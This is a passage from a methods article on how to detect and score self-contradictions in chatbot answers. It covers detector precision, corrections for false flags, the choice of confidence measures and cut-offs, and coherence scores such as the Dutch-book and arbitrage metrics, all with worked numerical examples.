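| Computer code | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

SelfCheck-NLI did better than semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. On science problems and code, semantic entropy did better for three of the four, but neither method did well. Both miss errors that a model repeats every time.

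Results for the same method also vary between studies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for semantic entropy on question answering, using different models and datasets. An assessor shouldn't assume that a published figure will hold for a new set of questions.

*LegalWiz* (2025) tested contradiction detectors directly on 100 pairs of statements from within legal documents. An NLI classifier had a recall of 81.6% but a precision of only 37.3%. An LLM judge had a recall of 76.3% and a precision of 74.4%. A hybrid that weighted the two by their confidence reached an F1 of 89.5%.

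These percentages fit a test set with 38 real contradictions and 62 harmless pairs. If so, the classifier flagged 31 of the contradictions and 52 of the harmless pairs, a slightly higher share of the harmless pairs than of the contradictions. The judge wrongly flagged only 10 harmless pairs. The set is small and legal prose is unusual, but the result is a reason not to rely on an untested classifier.

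*Privacy Washing* (2026) found a similar problem in companies' privacy policies. The researchers selected pairs with an NLI classifier and sent them to three LLM judges from different providers. The judges initially confirmed 33 of 293 pairs in one collection and 99 of 663 in another. They were unanimous on 83.6% of the 293 pairs, but their chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect. Kappa is lower because the judges rejected most pairs and so would often have agreed by chance. In a pilot, judges also dismissed some pairs that a human reviewer considered genuine contradictions.

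Using a classifier to select pairs and a judge to check them therefore seems a sensible default, but either step can miss contradictions. Neither study compared separate answers from a chatbot, so an assessor still needs to test this approach on their own material.

### Hedges that count twice

Suppose a model answers "It was probably Hong Kong" in one session and "It was probably Japan" in another. Under the rule from the previous section, this is a hedged contradiction. But a detector may label it neutral because two uncertain guesses seem compatible. If the assessor also gives hedged contradictions a lower weight, the hedges reduce the penalty twice.

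For example, a classifier might give a contradiction probability of 0.95 to a pair of plain claims and 0.40 to the hedged versions. With a weight of 0.5 for hedging, the hedged pair should add 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to the penalty, but it adds only 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the assessor counts only pairs with a probability above 0.5, the hedged pair adds nothing.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used NLI to compare models' sentences with reference passages. The researchers attributed the large number of neutral labels to the models' hedged style, but they did not compare the labels for hedged and plain versions of the same sentences. An assessor can easily do this by running the detector on both versions.

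The remedy is to remove the hedges, compare the plain claims, and apply the confidence weight afterwards. The simplest way to find the hedges is with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a list that includes "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "seem", and ignores any match with a negation in the three words before it. Liu and Cohan instead prompt a language model to extract the hedges, which also catches phrases such as "I am not too sure".

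Deleting hedging words is not always enough. "I doubt that it was Japan" has to become "It was not Japan", because deleting "I doubt that" would reverse the meaning. "May" is a hedge in "this may be safe" but gives permission in "patients may take two tablets". Qualifiers such as "in most adults" should stay, since they are part of the claim.

Removing hedges can also create false contradictions, for example between "possibly P" and "possibly not P". Before removing hedges, the assessor should exclude the pairs that the previous section's table of verdicts does not count as contradictions, and keep the original wording of the remaining pairs for the confidence weight.

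### When most flags are false

Suppose an assessor runs a detector on 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 30 (3%) are real contradictions. The detector has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 0.85, meaning it flags 85% of real contradictions, and a specificity of 0.97, meaning it passes 97% of the other pairs. The table shows the expected results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
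| Real contradictions | 25.5 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Other pairs | 29.1 | 940.9 | 970 |
| All pairs | 54.6 | 945.4 | 1,000 |

More than half of the flags are false, and the observed rate of 5.5% is almost twice the true rate. A model that never contradicted itself would still appear to do so in 3% of pairs. A second model with a true rate of 6% would have an observed rate of 7.9%, so it would appear to contradict itself about 45% more often than the first model, when it actually does so twice as often.

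The detector in this example is not unusually poor. If we assume that 17.7% of pairs were contradictory, ChatGPT's results on its own text in the 2023 experiment also imply a specificity of about 0.97. Its precision was 84% because contradictions were common in that experiment. If only 3% of pairs were contradictory, the same detector's precision would be below 50%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false positives cause most of the error when the thing being counted is rare. In the example, about half of the flags would still be false if the sensitivity rose from 0.85 to 1, whereas raising the specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 would cut the false flags from about 29 to 10.

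If the assessor knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0546 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0246 / 0.82 = 0.03. The numerator subtracts the false flags the detector would raise even if there were no contradictions, and the denominator corrects for the contradictions it misses. If the result is negative, the assessor should report zero.

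*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. For the NLI classifier in the legal test, the denominator would be about −0.02, which would make the formula useless. No formula can recover the true rate when a detector flags nothing, either. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in transaction agents, and it flagged no cases in one batch.

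### How many pairs to label by hand

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some pairs that the detector has also judged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which about 200 labels, half of each type, narrow the 95% confidence interval to 10 percentage points. That is far too wide for a true rate of 3%. By the paper's variance formula, 200 labels would give the worked example a margin of error of about ±4.3 points.

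Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the detector's specificity. An error of one percentage point in that estimate changes the corrected rate by about 1.2 percentage points. Most of the labels should therefore go to pairs that do not conflict.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula on a different task, deciding whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. From 164 labelled pairs, the researchers estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, close to the figures in the example. But the specificity estimate comes from 94 pairs, three of which the judge got wrong, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99. Across that range, a detector would wrongly flag between about 10 and 87 of 970 pairs without a contradiction.

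Labelling a random sample of pairs by hand and ignoring the detector may be more efficient. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction gives tighter estimates than hand labels alone only if the detector is accurate enough for the contradiction rate being estimated. If 3% of pairs are contradictory and the detector's sensitivity is 0.85, its specificity would have to be just above 0.98.

Another option is prediction-powered inference, which starts from the contradiction rate in a random hand-labelled sample and uses the detector to adjust it. If the detector flags a smaller share of pairs in that sample than in the full set, the sample probably contains too few contradictions, so the method raises the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting estimate has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate.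 The table applies the two papers' variance formulas to the worked example, assuming the detector can judge an unlimited number of pairs.

| Method | Labels for a margin of 2 points | Labels for a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 440 | about 1,770 |
| Hand labels alone | about 280 | about 1,120 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | about 175 | about 695 |

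With only 1,000 pairs, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have a margin of about 1.7 points even if the assessor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly.

With the Rogan-Gladen correction, an assessor may be able to reuse the same labels for several models. Prediction-powered inference needs a new random sample from each model, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it becomes biased if contradictions are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full set. But reusing labels is safe only if the detector is equally accurate on every model's text. In Mündler and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT's recall ranged from 79.7% on GPT-4's text to 89.0% on Llama 2's, so an assessor should at least check a few dozen pairs from each model.

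All these methods correct the overall rate without showing which flags are false. A penalty that depends on how confident each contradiction was requires knowing which pairs are real contradictions. For a set of 1,000 pairs, it therefore seems best to have people check all 55 or so flagged pairs, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many contradictions the detector missed. If a sample of 200 contained none, the assessor could be about 95% sure that no more than 1.5% of the unflagged pairs, or roughly 14, were contradictions. This takes about 255 labels, and the confidence weights then apply only to contradictions that a person has confirmed.

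## Measuring how confidently each statement was made

After confirming which pairs are real contradictions, the assessor needs to know how confident the model was in each statement. There are four common measures, and they can give different results. Suppose a model writes "It was Japan" in half of its answers and "It was Hong Kong" in the other half, without hedging. This is a confident contradiction if confidence is measured by wording, but the model is only about 50% sure of either place if confidence is measured by how often it gives each answer.

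An assessor can reasonably judge confidence by an answer's wording or by how often the model repeats the answer. The wording affects how a user will treat a single answer, while the rate of repetition estimates the model's own uncertainty. The assessor has to choose between these measures before counting confident contradictions.

### Four measures

The measure that takes the least computation is a probability that the model states with its answer. The assessor adds a line to the prompt asking for a percentage, which works with any model and adds only a few words to the output. The number matters to users only if the product displays it or other software acts on it.

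Asking for confidence can also change the answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave trivia questions to seven small models. When told to express confidence as one of ten verbal classes instead of a percentage, five of the models fell below 5% accuracy. This may be because the new instruction was to rate how likely "the answer above" was to be correct, with no instruction to give an answer first.

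A second measure, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer and asked whether that answer is true. Reading it directly requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. Some researchers therefore ask the model to write the probability as a number. This needs only one more call to the model, but the result is another self-report.

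Decisiveness is how certain a statement sounds to a reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. An LLM judge can score it from the text alone. Liu and Cohan tested eight judges on 800 texts that people had already rated. Scores from the best judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a correlation of 0.68 with the average human rating. They also compared its scores for common hedges with an earlier survey of the probabilities people attach to them. Its mean score for "probably" was 0.68, and the survey median was 0.70, with the middle half of responses between 0.60 and 0.75.

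A low score can indicate a confident denial. The judge gave "highly unlikely" 0.06 and "almost no chance" 0.03, so the scale measures how likely the claim sounds. An assessor who treated every low score as uncertainty would mistake "There's almost no chance it was Japan" for an extreme hedge. Scoring the claim the model is making, "It was not Japan", avoids this mistake and would give about 0.97.

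The fourth measure is sampled confidence, the share of repeated answers that agree with, or do not contradict, the original. It needs no special access but takes the most computation. Liu and Cohan collected 20 further responses to each question and had a judge compare every sentence of the original with all 20.

| Measure | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Text only | A few words | Risk to users, if they see the number |
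| P(True) | Next-word probabilities, or text only for a written number | One call | The model's own uncertainty |
| Decisiveness | Text only | One call to a judge | Risk to users who read the wording |
| Sampled confidence | Text only | Several answers, plus comparisons | The model's own uncertainty |

None of these measures gives direct access to what the model has computed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models to detect planted errors. The classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the best signal in the output reached only 0.57 to 0.62. A model can therefore carry information about an error that its stated confidence does not reflect. But the classifiers were no better than chance at predicting whether a planted error would lead the model to a wrong answer.

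### The circularity trap

Sampled confidence causes a problem when the assessor uses the same answers to find contradictions and to measure confidence. Suppose 24 of 30 answers to one prompt are "Japan" and six are "Hong Kong". "Japan" then has a confidence of 0.80 and "Hong Kong" 0.20. The shares of two conflicting answers can't add up to more than 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.5. If both answers must reach 0.8 for a contradiction to count as confident, none of the 144 conflicting pairs can qualify, however firmly the model worded its answers.

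The earlier measure of overconfidence, mean confidence minus 0.5, fails in the same way. Two shares that add up to at most 1 have a mean of at most 0.5, so the measure would never show excess confidence in a contradiction, however the model behaved.

There are two exceptions, but neither is very useful. If confidence is the share of answers that do not contradict a statement, vague answers can raise the confidence of two contradictory statements. With two answers of "Japan", two of "Hong Kong" and 26 of "somewhere in East Asia", both places have a confidence of 0.93. Small samples can also produce high scores by luck. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, three further samples will all match the original 12.5% of the time.

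Sampled confidence can still be a reasonable estimate of the model's uncertainty, since a model that splits its answers evenly between two places is, in one sense, unsure. But it would be a mistake to report the absence of confident contradictions as a finding about the model.

One solution is to measure confidence separately, for example by decisiveness or a stated probability. The other is to compare two prompts and estimate confidence from how often the answers to each prompt agree. Suppose the model answers "Japan" in 18 of 20 responses to the original question and "Hong Kong" in 17 of 20 responses to a paraphrase. The confidences are 0.90 and 0.85, so this is a confident contradiction at a cut-off of 0.8. The two sets of answers have to stay separate. If the other two answers to the original question are "Hong Kong" and the other three to the paraphrase are "Japan", pooling all 40 gives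 shares of 0.525 and 0.475, which are both below the cut-off, so the confident contradiction would be missed.

With twenty answers per prompt, the 95% interval for 18 out of 20 still runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so many pairs near the cut-off could fall on either side. The assessor should also use the temperature setting that users get, because answers barely vary at temperature zero and almost every conflict between prompts will look confident.

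Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, measured how much a model's answers varied across seven rewordings of a problem, and separately how much they varied across seven attempts at the original wording. In one mathematics problem, Qwen3-8B answered A to three of the rewordings and E to two, and gave no usable answer to the other two. Four of the 21 possible pairs of answers matched and 17 did not, which the researchers scored as an inconsistency of 0.81. Only six of those 17 pairs were contradictions, because the other 11 included a missing answer.

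They collected only one answer to each rewording, though, so we can't tell whether the model would have repeated "A" or "E" under the same wording, and we can't class the contradictions as confident or hedged.

### Can models report their own confidence?

Stated probabilities avoid the trap, but they are useful as evidence of the model's uncertainty only if they are lower when the model is more likely to be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, September 2026) reports an encouraging result from testing DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model gave an answer with a probability, then judged that answer in a second call by writing a number for P(True). The researchers also drew three further answers and counted how many matched the first. The table gives each measure's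 AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), written as a number | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated probability and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement did worst because the models often repeated their errors. All three further answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. No answer can score higher than full agreement, so DeepSeek's four repeated errors could at best tie with its correct answers, which limited the AUROC of agreement for DeepSeek to 0.78. More samples would raise that limit only if some of those errors stopped being unanimous. This is possible, since an answer that a model gives 80% of the time will match in all three samples about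 half the time.

The models' reported confidence was less stable than you would expect from their AUROCs. Meyer and colleagues kept the questions and answers fixed and asked for P(True) again in two equivalent ways, once as the probability of being right and once as the probability of being wrong. P(True) changed by an average of between 0.043 and 0.084, and it crossed a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

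Other studies found self-reports close to useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters and is available to developers. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.529 on TriviaQA, while agreement among five samples reached 0.749. On arithmetic problems the figures were 0.519 and 0.789. Cacioli's seven small models had AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 on 524 TriviaQA questions.

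Agreement therefore performed similarly in the Meyer and Pandey studies, with AUROCs between about 0.75 and 0.79. Their results differ almost only on stated confidence, and there are several possible explanations.

The most convincing objection to using stated confidence is that some models give nearly the same number every time. Apple's model had a mean stated confidence of 98.8% across two sets of factual questions. In Cacioli's study, models gave an average of 91.7% of their answers a confidence of at least 95%, and two models never went below 50%. If a model gives every answer the same probability, its AUROC is 0.5 regardless of how many answers are correct. DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 must have varied their numbers to score above 0.93.

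Larger models may do this better, but size is not the whole explanation. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 524 tasks. The study asked each model whether it wanted to keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it, rather than asking for a percentage. Fourteen models passed a basic check that their replies were informative, but their mean AUROC was only 0.624. Two yes-or-no choices allow only four levels of confidence, and most models kept nearly all their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers and was right about 94% of the time both on the answers it kept and on those it withdrew.

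DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031, which is far worse than guessing. Only 25.3% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew. Its choices separated correct answers from incorrect ones well, but in reverse, so the model may have misunderstood the choice. An assessor who used its replies without checking for this would record its confident answers as unconfident and its unconfident answers as confident.

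Question difficulty can also raise an AUROC. If some questions are about famous people and others about obscure ones, a model can do well by stating less confidence whenever the person is obscure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) removes this effect by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Difficulty probably does not explain most of the gap here, because the high and low results both include questions from TriviaQA. (The near-chance figure for stated confidence in the C3 study came from SimpleQA, which is harder.)

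Difficulty is a bigger problem when the assessor applies the scores to contradictions, because both statements answer the same question. If a model's confidence reflects only how hard the question is, the two statements will get similar probabilities, which won't help identify the false one. The assessor can test for this on contradictions with known answers by counting how often the true statement received the higher confidence. Agreement also varies with difficulty. Bao and colleagues found that models were less consistent across rewordings of problems that other models often got wrong, even when they had answered the original wording correctly.

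Errors in the answer key explain part of the difference. Automatic scoring marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked these by hand and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct. For example, the software had rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell". They also excluded one disputed question for both models. If the mislabelled answers had the same confidence as other correct ones, leaving them in would have reduced both AUROCs to roughly 0.8. That is a large drop, but both would still be well above 0.5.

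The same study shows why people should check a judge's labels too. Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 biographical claims by DeepSeek with Wikipedia articles. Sonnet 5 marked 20 as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of those labels. The remaining five claims had a mean stated confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for supported claims. With a cut-off of 0.8, a typical false claim in this set would therefore count as confident, although five claims are too few to generalise from.

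The small sample in the September study is a reason to doubt its exact values, but sample size can't explain the near-chance results elsewhere. DeepSeek made nine errors, each of which determines a ninth of its AUROC, so one more error made with high confidence could have lowered it by about 0.1. In a separate test on about 2,900 factual questions, Pandey and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.471 for Apple's model (95% interval 0.456 to 0.485). An assessor needs about 550 questions to collect 50 errors from a model that is right 91% of the time.

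Stated confidence seems to depend heavily on the model and on how the assessor asks for it. A good result for Sonnet 5 doesn't show that the confidence numbers from a small model on a phone can be trusted, so each model needs its own check.

### What "probably" means in different tasks

Instead of asking the model for numbers, an assessor can translate its hedges into probabilities, for example by counting "probably" as 0.7. This gives a reasonably good estimate of how a reader will understand the word, but the hedging study by Liu and Cohan shows that it is a poor estimate of the model's own uncertainty.

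They instructed 13 models to express any uncertainty in words, using at most one hedge per sentence. A judge then compared the claim in each sentence with 20 further responses to the same question. Each response scored 0 if it was consistent with the sentence, 1 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. The sampled confidence was 1 minus the average score. For example, if 14 responses are consistent with a sentence, four contradict it and two do neither, its confidence is 1 − (4 + 1)/20 = 0.75.

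To find the confidence behind a phrase, Liu and Cohan averaged these scores over all the sentences containing it in one dataset. They left out phrases that a model used fewer than ten times. The table shows some results for Qwen3-32B. The questions in PopQA are about people and creative works, those in HaluEval are about whether a response contains fabricated material, and those in SciQ are science exam questions.

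| Phrase | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model gave the same answer much more consistently when it said "possibly" on a science exam than when it said "probably" on SimpleQA. This is probably because it used the same words for easy and hard tasks, so the level of agreement behind each word depended on how hard the task was. Across the 11 datasets, the confidence behind Qwen3-32B's phrases rose with its accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.66.

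A dictionary of hedges built on one dataset can therefore be inaccurate on another. For GPT-5, values from the same dataset differed from the sampled confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on average, while values from a different dataset differed by 0.26. For Qwen3-32B, the differences were 0.11 and 0.13, so the loss of accuracy is not always large. The instruction to hedge may also have made the models hedge more than they normally would, and the values could be different in ordinary conversations.

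If a model answers "probably Japan" to one prompt and "probably Hong Kong" to the other, a reader will therefore see both answers as hedged, whatever the task. An assessor who wants to know how sure the model was would do better to sample answers to each prompt separately.

### Setting the cut-off

The assessor should first choose the measure, based on who or what uses the output. If people read the answers without a displayed probability, decisiveness is the natural choice. If software sends answers below 0.80 to a clerk, the assessor should use the same number and cut-off as the software. Separate agreement rates or P(True) are more suitable for research into the model's own uncertainty.

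A contradiction is confident only if both statements were made confidently, so the assessor should compare the lower of the two confidences with the cut-off. For example, a pair with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60 is a hedged contradiction at any cut-off above 0.60.

The next step is to check that the measure separates answers at all. Cacioli rejects a confidence signal if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of answers fall on the same side of 0.5. The second rule is too strict for very accurate models. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 97% of the time should give nearly all its answers a probability above 0.5, so it would fail. Applying the 95% rule at the intended cut-off makes more sense, because a "confident" label that covers almost every answer distinguishes very little.

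If an app fails this check by displaying "99%" beside every answer, all its contradictions are still confident from the user's point of view, and the assessor should count them that way. But the number doesn't indicate the model's own uncertainty, so the assessor needs another measure for that. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) suggests asking the model to rate something other than its confidence. Using the most informative self-rating instead raised the AUROC for predicting failure by 8 to 10 percentage points on average, and ratings of effort contributed most.

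The assessor should then test the cut-off on questions with known answers. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) shows how much error rates can differ between models at the same confidence level. Six models answered about 1,270 questions and gave a probability for each answer they chose. Among answers at 0.90 or above, the error rate was 1.71% for one model (15 of 877) and 10.82% for another (110 of 1,017). A third model gave only 199 answers a probability that high.

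A common cut-off is still right for assessing risk to users, because a reader is likely to treat "90%" the same way whichever model produced it. For comparing the models' own uncertainty, it seems fairer to give each model a separate cut-off, chosen so that all the models are wrong equally often above their cut-offs. The assessor should set these cut-offs using a different set of questions, before looking at the contradictions.

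Asking for confidence again in different words is also worthwhile. In the September study, this moved 4% to 9% of single answers across the 0.8 threshold. A contradiction contains two answers, so if these changes were independent and as common in contradictory pairs as in single answers, between 8% and 17% of pairs would have at least one answer that crossed. The assessor can report how many pairs changed from confident to hedged, or the reverse.

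The results should include counts of contradictions at several confidence cut-offs. The table gives invented figures for two models with 30 confirmed contradictions each, in sets of the same size.

| Cut-off | Model X, confident | Model X, hedged | Model Y, confident | Model Y, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 21 | 12 | 18 |

Model X has more confident contradictions than the other model at cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.80, but fewer at 0.90. Half of the 18 it has at 0.80 lie between 0.80 and 0.90. Unless the product's own threshold determines the cut-off, the assessor should report that the two models contradict themselves equally often and that which one has more confident contradictions depends on the cut-off.

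## Scoring contradictions between stated probabilities

A cut-off sorts contradictions into confident and hedged, so a small change in one stated probability can move a pair of answers from one group to the other. If the model states probabilities, the assessor can instead give each pair a score that rises smoothly with the size of the conflict. Several such scores need no answer key, but they give different results. Pair A (0.95 for P and 0.95 for not-P) scores 4.5 times as high as pair B (0.60 for each) on two of them, and about 40 times as high on a third.

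### The gap and the guaranteed bet

If a model states probability p for P and q for not-P, coherence requires p + q = 1. The simplest score is the linear gap, |p + q − 1|, which is 0.90 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.05 for C (0.95 and 0.10). The gap is an absolute value, so a sum of 0.10 scores the same as a sum of 1.90. This is reasonable, because a model that gives both P and not-P a probability of 0.05 has nearly ruled out two claims, one of which must be true.

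Suppose a bookmaker uses the model's probabilities as prices for tickets that pay 1 if a claim is true. The gap is then the profit a bettor can guarantee by trading one ticket on P and one on not-P. With pair A, the bettor sells the bookmaker both tickets for 0.95 each. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor collects 1.90, pays out 1 and keeps 0.90. If the prices add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both tickets instead. The profit per unit staked is half the gap, or 0.45 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.025 for C. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that one exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

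For these three pairs, the profit equals mean confidence minus 0.5, the measure of overconfidence in the first table of probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, where the size of an adjustment is the largest change to any one probability. For A, the nearest coherent pair is 0.50 and 0.50, which changes each probability by 0.45.

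The gap measures incoherence in general, so a large gap does not always mean that the two answers contradict each other. Suppose that in pair D a model gives P a probability of 0.95 and not-P a probability of 0.30. The gap is 0.25, which is larger than B's, but 0.30 for not-P implies 0.70 for P, so both answers favour P. An assessor who wants to penalise only contradictions should first select the pairs in which p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and then score those.

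### A score that grows faster near certainty

A bookmaker who offered contradictory prices and never changed them would lose without limit, because a bettor could repeat the same trade forever. Dividing the loss by the amount staked gives a finite score. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a market in which prices move as people trade. In such a market, a trader who moves the probability of a claim from a to b earns ln b − ln a if the claim is true and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it is false. Either amount can be negative.

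With pair A, the trader moves both probabilities from 0.95 to 0.50. If P is true, the move on P loses ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. Not-P is then false, and the model gave that outcome a probability of only 0.05, so the move on not-P earns ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30. The trader makes 1.66 overall, and would make the same if P were false. With pair B, the trader loses 0.18 on one move and gains 0.22 on the other, a net gain of 0.04.

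In general, the trader moves P to some probability r and not-P to 1 − r, choosing r so that the profit is the same either way. This happens when

r / (1 − r) = √( p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) )

and the guaranteed profit, which Paleka and colleagues call the arbitrage metric, is then

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

For C, r is 0.929 and the metric is 0.009. A therefore counts about 41 times as much as B and about 180 times as much as C.

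Most of the difference between 4.5 and 41 comes from squaring. When p and q are equal, the formula reduces to −ln(1 − g²), where g is the linear gap. For small gaps this is close to g², and squaring turns a ratio of 4.5 into one of about 20. The remaining factor of two comes from the logarithm, which makes the score rise more steeply as the gap approaches 1. In the betting example, this effect appears in the 2.30 that the trader earned on an outcome to which the model had given a probability of only 0.05.

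This steepness also makes the metric infinite when a model gives 100% to both P and not-P, and the average over all pairs is then infinite too. The assessor has to replace 100% with a slightly lower cap, and the result depends heavily on the choice of cap. A pair at 0.99 scores 3.23 and a pair at 0.999 scores 5.52, which equals the total score of 135 copies of B. Many models give most answers a confidence close to 100%, so their average may depend more on the cap than on how often they contradict themselves. It seems best to state the cap and report the share of pairs scoring above a threshold alongside the average.

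Paleka and colleagues defend the logarithm by comparing two pairs of probabilities for P and not-P: 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.10, but the arbitrage metric is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. In the second pair, one reply puts the chance that P is false at 11% and the other at 1%, an elevenfold difference that would matter a great deal to an engineer or an insurer. But both replies favour P, so someone who only wants to know whether to believe P would act the same way on either. The metric is therefore better suited to decisions that depend on small risks than to counting conflicting answers.

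The same researchers propose a second score based on a statistical test. They imagine a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the world many times and counting how often the event occurs. Such a forecaster's estimates of P and not-P would rarely add up to exactly 1, so the frequentist metric divides the gap by the amount of random error to expect:

|p + q − 1| / √( p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001 )

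The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for random error, so the metric penalises a given gap more heavily there. It scores A at 2.90, B at 0.29 and C at 0.13, which makes A about 10 times as bad as B.

### A floor under the Brier score

The Brier score offers a reason for the extra weight that does not involve an imaginary market. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better, and it normally requires knowing what happened. But for P and not-P there are only two possibilities:

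if P is true, the mean score is ((1 − p)² + q²) / 2

if P is false, it is (p² + (1 − q)²) / 2

The smaller of the two scores is the best the pair could get. For B it is (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, and for A it is (0.0025 + 0.9025)/2 = 0.4525. Because p and q are equal in both pairs, these are also the worst possible scores, so the assessor knows each pair's score whichever way the facts turn out. A forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25, which is slightly better than B and much better than A.

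C's minimum score is 0.006, but if P is false, its actual score is 0.856, nearly twice as bad as A's.

The assessor can also work out how much of the Brier score comes from incoherence alone. If we shift p and q by half the gap each, so that they add up to 1, the mean Brier score falls by a quarter of the squared gap, whether P is true or false. The model could have avoided this loss without learning anything about P. The loss is 0.81/4 = 0.2025 for A, about 20 times the 0.04/4 = 0.01 for B.

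The arbitrage metric is also the guaranteed improvement in a total score, but under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. The table compares the scores, including those for pair D, which is incoherent but not contradictory.

| Score | A (0.95, 0.95) | B (0.60, 0.60) | C (0.95, 0.10) | D (0.95, 0.30) | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
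| Linear gap | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Betting profit per unit staked | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Frequentist metric | 2.90 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Arbitrage metric | 1.66 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.128 | 41 |
| Lowest possible Brier score | 0.4525 | 0.26 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 1.7 |
| Avoidable part of the Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.016 | 20 |

Only the lowest possible Brier score ranks B as worse than D. The other measures all give D a higher score, although D's replies agree on which claim is more likely. This is another reason to select the contradictory pairs before scoring them.

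A is worse than B on every score, but the size of the difference depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises confident errors. The right weight for those errors can't be calculated from the probabilities alone, so the assessor has to choose one that suits how the model will be used.

### Questions with many possible answers

The betting argument also works when a question has more than two possible answers. If a model gives each of three places a 0.95 probability of having the highest life expectancy, a bettor can sell three tickets for a total of 2.85 and pay out 1 on at most one of them. The guaranteed profit is 1.85, or 0.62 per ticket. If the three probabilities add up to less than 1, no profit is guaranteed, since a fourth place might be the right answer.

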